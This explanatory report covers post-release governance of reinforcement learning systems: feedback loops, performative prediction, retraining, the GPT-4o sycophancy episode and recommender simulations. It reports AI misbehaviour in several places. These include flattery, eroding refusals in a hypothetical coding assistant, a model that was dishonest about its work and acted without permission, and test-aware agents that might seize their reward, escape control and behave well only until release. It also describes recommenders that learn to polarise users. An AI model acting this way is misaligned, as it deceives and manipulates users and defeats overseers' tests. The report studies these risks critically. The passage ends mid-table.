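# Governing reinforcement learning systems after release

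## How a reinforcement learning system acts, learns and changes its surroundings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Researchers and companies have applied it to games, robots, traffic, power grids, drug dosing, video feeds and chatbots. Once such a system is in public use, its actions affect people, whose reactions can become data for its next round of training. Governing the system after release therefore means keeping track of what earns reward, how the system changes, and what changes around it.

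### A video app and its parts

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the basic terms with a hypothetical video app. The app has to pick a video to play when a user opens it, and another to play automatically when the user swipes to skip a video or watches it to the end.

In a video app that uses reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the part of the system that chooses the next video, and each choice is an *action*. Its *observations* are the app's records of which videos the user watched or skipped, when, and how much of each. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It might include the fact that the user is tired, or is eleven years old and holding a parent's phone, and the app observes very little of this. The standard mathematical model, a Markov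 decision process, assumes that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. Engineers often use recent history as a stand-in for the state, which requires the strong assumption that a person's recent viewing captures everything relevant to what happens next.

The *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In the video app, it gives a probability to each video the app could show next, given the viewing history so far. An engineer could write a policy by hand. The white paper starts with one that shows recent videos on the topic the user most often watches to the end. Under this policy, the user gets bored of the topic, and the app never discovers other topics the user would have liked.

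In reinforcement learning, the designer sets only the general form of the rule, leaving many adjustable numbers (the parameters, written θ), and then picks a *reward*, the number that training should increase. For a system that recommends videos, total watch-time is the natural choice. The algorithm shows videos, measures how long people watch, and adjusts θ to favour choices that led to more watch-time. Sometimes it has to explore by showing videos whose reward is uncertain, and otherwise it exploits what has worked.

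A supervised model, the more familiar kind, could take the same logs and predict how many minutes a given user will spend on a given video. Developers would judge it by its accuracy. In reinforcement learning the minutes are the thing to push up, and the agent's own choices determine which data come in. Nobody opens the app in order to maximise total watch-time, of course, so a policy can do very well by its reward and badly by its users. (The same authors propose a regularly revised document, the Reward Report, for recording such choices.)

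### Counting later rewards

One good video is not the whole aim. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give the quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here t is the step number (in the app, each video is one step), r_t is the reward at step t, and H is the last step included. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 gives each later reward less weight than the one before. Together, H and γ set the *horizon*, which is how far ahead an action's consequences count.

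Suppose a session lasts three videos and the app has two candidates for the first. If it shows a compilation of stunts, the user watches for 5 minutes, gets a little sick of the app, and watches the next two videos for 1 minute each. If it shows a slow documentary about canals, the user watches for 2 minutes but becomes more interested, and watches the next two videos for 3 and 4 minutes.

| Discount factor γ | Compilation first (5, 1, 1) | Documentary first (2, 3, 4) | The app shows |
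|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 5.75 | 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 | Compilation |
| 0.9 | 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71 | 2 + 2.7 + 3.24 = 7.94 | Documentary |

The system's choice changes at a γ of about 0.72. The user and the videos are the same in both rows, and an engineer changed only γ. At a γ of 0.9, a minute of watching ten videos from now counts for about 35% of a minute now, and at 0.5 it counts for about 0.1%. If H is 0, only the first video counts, so the system chooses the compilation whatever γ is.

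A system that gives more weight to future rewards can still be bad for users. A discount factor (γ) of 0.9 would also favour an opening video that got the user hooked on a string of worse ones, provided the later minutes added up to enough viewing time.

### Three kinds of feedback

In this field, "feedback" can mean any of three different loops, which discussions of recommender systems and chatbots often confuse. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish them by what changes in each.

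A thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off by a fixed rule, which changes the temperature it reads next. This is *control feedback*, in which a system reacts to what it observes while its policy stays the same. The video app does this too. A user who skips three football clips and finishes a cookery clip may get more cookery because the same policy now receives a different history. In a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, and the observation is whatever part of it fits into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. The action is the reply, and the user's answer moves the conversation to its next state.

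Users can easily mistake control feedback for learning. An app can seem to its user to be learning about them even if its parameters have not changed in a year.

If the thermostat also records how well it held the target temperature and uses that record to adjust how quickly it turns on the furnace, data from use changes the rule itself. This is *behavioural feedback*. In the video app, watch-times shift θ, so two users with identical histories can get different videos if one of them opens the app a month later. A chatbot's developer might use ratings to train the next version. Meta built BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022, around this idea. Users could mark a reply as biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta intended to use the marks in later updates.

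Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible if someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer that person more of them. The question is fair, but the example conflates two feedback loops. Control feedback is enough to explain what happens to that viewer, because the system can respond to an extremist viewing history with more extremist videos without any learning. Behavioural feedback adds a risk to everyone else. If those videos hold attention, an updated policy may begin offering them to people who never looked for them.

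*Exogenous feedback* happens outside the system, when people, markets or institutions change in response to it. Smart thermostats may alter what temperature households find comfortable, and enough of them alter a town's electrical load. Video creators notice what an app promotes and make more of it, which could mean more outrage and conspiracy theories if those keep people watching. Web search and several writing trades are already changing in response to chatbots. Exogenous feedback is narrower than "distribution shift", the statistician's term for any change in the data a model receives, because it includes only changes the system helps cause. A cold winter changes a thermostat's data but is not exogenous feedback.

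The boundary between control feedback and exogenous feedback depends partly on the designer. Suppose a viewer's tastes slowly drift because of what an app shows. If the app observes enough and its horizon is long enough, the agent's planning takes that drift into account. Otherwise, the drift is an external change that the agent does not anticipate. Contextual bandits, a simpler family of methods common in targeted advertising, choose the best action for the present context and assume that the choice does not affect the next context, so they ignore the drift. Gilbert and colleagues see this as an advantage because an algorithm that does not plan ahead cannot plan to manipulate users. But the model then omits every lasting effect on users, and someone has to monitor those effects by other means. Any system will omit some effects, since no designer can fit everything that a large system disturbs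 into one reward and one horizon.

### Training once, in batches, or during use

Behavioural feedback occurs only if users' reactions can change the system's parameters. Some developers use offline reinforcement learning, in which they train a policy once on a log of past behaviour and then release it without any means for users' reactions to update it. This avoids trial and error on live users, but the policy cannot detect when the log no longer reflects current conditions.

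At the other extreme, the parameters change while people use the product. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users, is about the closest real example of the hypothetical app. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its advertising recommender, which trains continuously on impressions, clicks, watch times and conversions, with periodic rounds of reinforcement learning. An earlier Kuaishou system used reinforcement learning on users' real reactions once full deployment had supplied enough of them. In a live comparison, that training raised time spent in the app by about 0.3%, according to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025).

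Repeated batch retraining lies between the two. Developers collect data for a while, train a new version, swap it in and start collecting again. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery platform in seven regions that went through five such rounds, using failures from live conversations as training material. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ships a coding model retrained on its users' responses as often as every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. One product can also combine several update speeds. The recommender design in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) makes small local adjustments within the hour, synchronises all its parameters hourly, and leaves room for full retraining over days or weeks.

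Continuous learning and batch retraining have the same structure, which a line of notation makes plain. Let θ_k be the parameters of version k, and D(θ_k) the data that people produce while using that version. Then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \text{Train}\big(\theta_k, D(\theta_k)\big)$$

The loop runs through users because the data D depend on θ_k. People can only watch, skip or rate what version k showed them, so D contains no reactions to anything it left out. People also adapt to the system, as Gilbert and colleagues illustrate with the example of a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail. At first the face is a good predictor of clicks. Once a recommender trained on that pattern is released, makers of poor videos start adding famous faces to their thumbnails, and the pattern weakens. The next version then trains on the behaviour of people who have already responded to the last one. The loop exists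 whether k advances every ten minutes or every quarter, but the interval affects how quickly problems can build up and how long anyone has to catch them.

That equation does not require reinforcement learning. The music recommender that Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gryphon-v2* learned its rankings by imitating a larger model, which the developers class as supervised training. But in a live experiment at Yandex Music it received updates from listeners' recent behaviour, which closed the feedback loop. Gilbert and colleagues go further and treat a company's whole cycle of deploying, measuring and revising as "human-driven RL", with the engineers doing part of the algorithm's job. The metaphor is useful because it includes the many products that combine ordinary prediction models with hand-written rules and that nobody in the company would call reinforcement learning.

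Freezing a system's parameters stops the behavioural loop, but people can still respond to the system. Creators can study a frozen video recommender and produce what it favours, so the same policy, given the same user, then selects from a different pool of videos. Gilbert and colleagues cite Los Gatos, a Californian town whose suburban roads filled up when routing software kept predicting a short cut that could not carry the traffic. This can happen even if the software learns nothing. They make the same point about chatbots, whose parameters may be static while their effects on society keep changing. Developers can also replace a frozen model. OpenAI followed GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and fitted each in turn to the ChatGPT interface, so a product can adapt over the years even if its model is frozen from week to week.

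### Four levels of adaptation

A chatbot can also adapt to its user without any change to its parameters. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by where the adaptation is stored. They describe a system by its internal state z, which may include past messages, saved notes and the model's parameters. The system samples its reply to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), so the same input can get a different reply when z changes.

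- **Frozen.** The state z never moves. Every query stands alone, and a given input has the same spread of possible outputs for every user on every day.
- **Within a conversation.** Information builds up from one turn to the next and disappears when the session ends.
- **Through stored memory.** The system writes to an external store, such as a file or a database, and reads from it in later sessions. The parameters stay as they were.
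- **Through changed parameters.** Experience after release alters the model itself, and the alteration persists.

A single product can combine several of these. "Frozen" has a stricter meaning here than in the common phrase "frozen model", which only means that the parameters do not change between releases. An assistant that keeps notes on its user may well run on a frozen model, but it is not a frozen system in this sense.

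Chatbots now routinely adapt within a conversation, and stored memory is also widely used. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reported in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* in November 2026. Both kinds of adaptation are control feedback if the notes count as part of what the model observes. From the outside, though, an agent that rewrites its own notes can be hard to distinguish from one whose policy has changed.

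Praising a general-purpose chatbot's answer does not change the model's weights, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026. Pacchiardi and colleagues class changing such a chatbot's parameters after release as still under research. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a system that updates a language-model agent from its experience in deployment and loads the new parameters straight into the running server. Engram, a start-up that trains an organisation's own knowledge into a model, had reached a pilot with Microsoft 365 by August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

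Recommenders are well ahead of chatbots here, as the Kuaishou case shows. Cursor's coding model is an exception among language models, but it fits the scheme awkwardly. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider, on the ground that these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation, and each of the model's five-hourly checkpoints (saved versions of its parameters) is formally a new version. The exclusion makes sense for deciding how to test a system that changes by itself, but it leaves out batch retraining, one of the main ways users' reactions shape the system they will later use.

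## Why a test before release does not settle what happens afterwards

A developer who tests a recommender before release is predicting how it will behave in use. The prediction will hold if the released system is the one the developer tested, if the public behaves like the people in the test, and if any serious effect appears before the test ends. A car's crash test meets these conditions fairly well, because the factory keeps building the same car, drivers' bodies do not adapt to its design, and a collision is over in a fraction of a second. A system that learns from its users can fail all three conditions, because it can keep changing after release, its users can adapt to it, and serious effects can take longer to appear than the test lasts.

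### When the tested system changes

Most language models are trained, frozen, evaluated and then released. Freezing ensures that testers and users get the same parameters. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, by the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI (2026), describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that is not frozen. Its parameters change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives little help with known vulnerabilities.

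Over the next six months, CodeBot gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Other users, most of them honest developers in a hurry, push back when it refuses a request. Because CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in. Nobody has attacked it, but it has changed enough that the evaluators' report no longer describes it accurately.

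CodeBot is hypothetical, but ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) already shows the same weakness. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, cites work in which developers weakened a language model's safety training by fine-tuning it on common, harmless data. The same parameters hold a model's skills and its refusals, so training that changes one can also change the other.

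Chatbots seldom learn continuously after release, but by August 2025 part of ChatGPT did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router decides which of several models answers each message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Testing each model separately therefore does not show which one a user will get next month.

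### When predictions change what they predict

A bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They treat D(θ), the data that a model's use produces, as a probability distribution and write retraining as

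$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_k)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for prediction errors, and Z is one case from the data. Each new version is the best fit to the data that the previous version helped produce.

Suppose a retailer forecasts weekly demand for a toy, in thousands, and gives the toy more shelf space when the forecast is higher. Average demand is 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast and ε measures how strongly shoppers respond to the extra display. The retailer starts with a forecast of 0 and sets θ to the current average demand at each retraining.

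| Version | Forecast (ε = 0.5) | Demand after release | Forecast (ε = 1.2) | Demand after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 3.64 | 5.37 |

Every forecast in the table equals the average of the data behind it, so a test on that data finds no bias in any version. With ε at 0.5, the error after release halves with each version and the forecasts approach 2. With ε at 1.2, the error grows by a fifth with each version and the forecasts diverge. The formula describes only the early stages, because a real shop has a limited number of customers. The retailer could tell the two cases apart by comparing each forecast with the demand that followed it, but would have to wait until after release to do so.

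Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle down:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. This movement is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The number c is the least curvature of the loss (the paper calls it γ, which we already use for the discount factor), and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For the retailer's squared error, c and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. When this holds, retraining converges to a single point, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each time.

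Retraining can fail if any part of the condition is not met. One counterexample can be applied to a traffic app. If the app puts the chance of a jam on a road at one half or more, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. If the app puts the chance lower, they all take the road and it jams. Retraining makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely, each matching what happened the day before.

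### A stable model need not be the best one

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model's loss measured after people have responded to it. The retailer's forecast of 2 is both. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction, to show that a model can be one without being the other.

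The coin in this example has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ at 0.1 and ε at 0.2, the stable model predicts 62.5% heads when X is +1, and 62.5% of the tosses come up heads. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but only 63.3% come up heads. Its forecasts are further from the true chance, yet its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344), because more extreme forecasts move the true chance further from 50%, which makes the tosses easier to predict.

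When the predictions are about people instead of coins, this creates an incentive to make those people more predictable, which is one reason researchers run experiments on manipulation. The loss does not measure whether anyone is better off. The paper also proves that stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small, so the gap between them matters most for systems that strongly influence their users.

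The theory assumes that the map D stays fixed, so the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone releases it. This limits where the theory applies, because it treats people as having no memory. Under this assumption, restoring an old version of the model would also restore the public's old behavior, and the mathematics leaves out habits that outlast the system.

### Policies that change their own surroundings

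In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) model environments in which the policy can change both the reward for each action and the probability of each next state. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment it has created, and optimal if no other policy would earn more even after the environment had responded to that other policy.

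Their smallest example has one state and two actions, which could be two kinds of video. If the app shows kind A with probability θ and kind B otherwise, A earns ½ − εθ and B earns ½ + εθ. Showing some of A makes B more rewarding, perhaps because variety keeps viewers interested. The average reward per video is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\theta(1 - 2\theta)$$

At ε = 0.2, showing A a quarter of the time earns 0.525 on average. But under that policy, B earns 0.55 and A only 0.45, so a policy retrained on the resulting data stops showing A. Even though the logs are interpreted correctly at every step, average reward falls to 0.5. It stays there because both kinds now earn the same, so further retraining brings no improvement.

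Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the designer adds enough *regularisation*, here a penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The strength of the penalty, λ, has to satisfy

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the required penalty 10,000 times larger. This is a worst-case guarantee and much less may do in practice, but it gives a reason to be more careful with longer horizons.

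In one set of simulations, a learner steered a shared token around a grid while other agents could give up some reward to override its moves. The learner retrained repeatedly, and the other agents adjusted to each new policy. Retraining did not settle on a stable policy when the other agents reacted too abruptly to small changes, or when the penalty was too weak.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to models with unlimited numbers of states, provided that a limited set of features describes them. Retraining can still converge to a poor policy. In a small simulation in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary retraining never left its starting policy, which chose among four actions at random, because that policy was already stable. An algorithm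 that took the environment's response into account did better. If successive versions agree with one another, a developer can therefore conclude that retraining has settled, but can tell little about whether the resulting policy is good.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the best-documented failure of a release test in a chatbot. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

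OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each involved reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

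The update then went through review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they talked more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its published principles for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

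OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just made the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the reward. A model trained for approval was therefore likely to pass a test of approval, even if it had other faults. The testers' unease had a different source, so it was more informative than its vagueness suggested.

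The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery was there on the first day, in a model whose parameters were not changing, so this was not a case of an evaluation going out of date. A decent sycophancy test would probably have caught it. The time limit on testing still mattered, though. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A user can enjoy one agreeable answer and be worse off after a month of them. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

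### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try an early version, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

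In August 2025, OpenAI reported the first results. On an offline test in which lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests of the main model, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline scores partly reflect how well the models learned to satisfy a grader. The live figures are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations, but they do not measure what happens to the people who receive sycophantic replies.

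Some users, however, found GPT-5 too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". A forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes the company's assurance that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but complains that "Great question!" was appearing where it had not before. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points to the strong bonds that people had formed with the older models. The performative model's assumption that the public has no memory fails here, because users kept the attachments and expectations that earlier versions had helped to form, even though OpenAI could change the model in a day.

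OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a further update in October 2025, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

The clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch is from September 2026. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a model due out in October. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. In 2025 OpenAI had used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block releases. One cancelled model does not show how many others should have been cancelled, and the original problem remains. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*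 reported that OpenAI was still working on getting ChatGPT to contradict its users when they are wrong.

### Agents that may recognise the test

A frozen model can also behave differently in a test and in use, if it can tell them apart. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell based a regulatory proposal on this possibility in a 2024 *Science* article. The proposal concerns *long-term planning agents*. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learning system with a long horizon.

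Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very capable agent of this kind will be good at getting reward. One way to get a lot of it is to take control of the process that supplies it, and keeping that control means removing anyone who might interfere. The argument applies only if the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, does not rule out tampering with its own reward, loses little by experimenting, and has some way of succeeding.

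Nobody can directly test whether an agent would escape human control without taking a serious risk. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains that such a test may give the agent the chance to escape. Testers could offer a fake chance in a simulated world, but this works only until an agent recognises the simulation. That agent has every reason to behave well until release. Cohen, a researcher at CHAI in Berkeley, adds that years of successful tests on agents that cannot recognise a test would not show how the first agent that can recognise one would behave.

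The *Science* article therefore recommends barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and having governments tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the rule if researchers found a way to verify safety, and he would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He has also proposed a safer design, in which an agent is sealed in a room and designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens.

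Academics most often object to Cohen's argument by calling it speculation. He replies that they seldom say which step is wrong. He has a point, but critics should question its assumptions, since nobody has shown that real training produces agents that pursue reward so single-mindedly. Parts of the worry have become less remote. Pearl reports that during tests in 2026, models extracted information from places online that were supposed to be off limits, and some deceived people who did not know they were dealing with a test. This is far less serious than taking over infrastructure, but it shows that a test can do harm outside the laboratory.

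The proposal's breadth is a harder problem, because the definition covers harmless and even excellent agents, and Cohen concedes that he cannot draw a tight line around the dangerous ones. He suggests a list of dangerous capabilities together with a threshold for the computation used in training, which he calls crude. A training threshold also does not account for the capability a developer can gain by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Position* (2025) accepts that testing advanced agents for catastrophic risks is dangerous but would regulate them according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

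Governments also might not pass such a law, and if one did, others might not follow. Cohen himself thinks a full ban may not be politically possible yet, and suggests export controls and more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime.

The proposal is much more convincing as a claim about evidence than as a draft law. If an agent might recognise a test, passing it is weak evidence of safety, and that evidence gets weaker as agents become more capable. A video recommender that picks clips by expected watch-time is far from able to recognise a test, but the concern is practical for an agent that operates computers and plans over days.

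### Retesting every version

Developers can solve much of this problem by testing again whenever the system changes. Oxford AIGI concedes that this works for frozen models, where an evaluation remains valid until the next release and the developer then runs another. CodeBot's weakening refusals would show up if someone froze a copy each week and repeated the malware questions. A sycophancy test before every GPT-4o update would probably have stopped the April one. Retesting deals with most sudden changes in behaviour, provided that the tests cover that behaviour.

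A model that changes every five hours needs cheap, automatic tests, but Chan points out that current safety evaluations are too expensive to run continually. She also warns that a model may adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its training. Developers can keep some questions secret and replace others, but this makes scores harder to compare over time.

Even accurate tests can miss slow effects. If a recommender narrows someone's interests over a year, an afternoon's test of each version will not detect it. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to test whole trajectories of behaviour, which helps detect changes in the system more than changes in its users.

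A test can also become outdated as people change how they use a system. In looking back on the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. A set of test conversations from 2024 would have included too few of this kind, and running the same set on each new version would not have corrected that.

Software can also get worse through a series of updates that each pass a retest. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration to let manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance. A natural rule accepts an update if it is better than the current version on at least one measure and not much worse on the others. If the rule allows a loss of two percentage points,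 software that detects 87% of blocked arteries in brain scans could go through five updates that each lose two points of detection but slightly reduce false alarms. All five would pass, and the software would then detect 77%.

Drug researchers use the term *bio-creep* for a series of approvals, each for something slightly worse than the last, that adds up to a large decline. Comparing every update with the original version limits bio-creep, but some updates will still pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes a worthless update 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 such updates passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that controlled the error rate across the whole series of tests greatly reduced bio-creep and still approved most of the real improvements.

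Those simulations kept the patient population constant. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the case where patients change too, and the earlier guarantees no longer hold. Evaluators can at least check medical software against a diagnosis. Feeds and chatbots often have no agreed right answer, and their past behaviour may have shaped the standards users now judge them by.

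Tests before release are still the least harmful way to find problems that exist on the first day, because the developer can find them before anyone is hurt. They show whether a model will answer a dangerous request today, and they compare two versions under the same conditions, which is seldom possible in live use. In the release tests for GPT-5, its main model was significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate and sexual exploitation content. OpenAI judged the exploitation cases to be of low severity, released the model and said that it would follow up. The tests had found the problem, and the decision to release was a separate one. The scores from release day are also the baseline for any later limit on drift.

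## What the evidence shows about effects on users and markets

Researchers have looked for harm from adaptive systems in simulations, controlled training of language models, live social media feeds and the price records of petrol stations. Simulations show what an algorithm learns if people behave as the programmer assumed, while randomised trials in live feeds show what happened to real people over weeks or months, but seldom what the algorithm had learned about them. Nearly all the evidence that systems learn to change their users comes from simulations, and the best trials with real users mostly study feeds that simply rank posts by predicted engagement.

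### How changing a user can pay better than serving one

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulate a feed that shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Seeing right-wing posts makes this user more partisan and so more likely to click on later left-wing posts, up to a maximum of 75%.

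Suppose that each right-wing post raises the chance of a click on later left-wing posts by five percentage points. If the feed opens with k right-wing posts (at most seven, where the ceiling takes effect) and fills the rest of an n-post session with left-wing ones, it can expect this many clicks:

$$0.1k + (n-k)(0.4 + 0.05k)$$

| Posts in the session | Clicks from left-wing posts only | Best number of right-wing posts to open with | Clicks with that opening |
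|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 7 | 17.95 |

In the long session, the feed gets 50% more clicks by provoking the user first. It only has to learn which sequences of posts lead to clicks, and needs no concept of politics or anger. In a session of five posts, provoking the user loses more clicks than it gains, so the incentive in this case comes from the longer horizon.

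Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, to train a policy on five simulated users. With left-wing users, the policy spent roughly the first quarter of a session testing their reactions, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts and the second half showing mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it showed centrist posts. The policy behaved the same way with users whose profiles were not used in training.

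A crude alternative, which showed random posts for a third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best, performed about as well. Manipulation therefore gained the system very little, but the system kept learning it in repeated training runs. The programmers had written the polarising effect into the simulation, based on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own, so the result does not show how strong that effect is in a real feed.

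### What other simulations add

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how a short horizon can fail as a remedy. In its test, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to value future rounds, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate scored better over time and got copied, so cooperation spread in large populations even though the discount factor was still 0.

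A company that tries several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever has the best month selects in much the same way. Even if its engineers set every version's horizon to a single click, the company could end up with one that gains by changing its users. Nobody has demonstrated this in a live product. In the toy news feed that Krueger and colleagues built, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made the simulated users' interests, and the mix of users who stayed, change faster. Some shift in interests was certain, because the simulation raised a user's interest in any topic the feed put first. The researchers also tried moving agents between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. That worked in the small tests but not in the news feed.

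In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used simulated users to quantify what a user loses when a recommender shifts their preferences. These simulated users gradually come to like whatever is convenient to like, given what the feed offers. The researchers scored each recommender by three sets of preferences: those users held when choosing, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the feed had shown them random items.

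| Recommender | Engagement, by preferences of the moment | The same choices, by initial preferences | The same choices, by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

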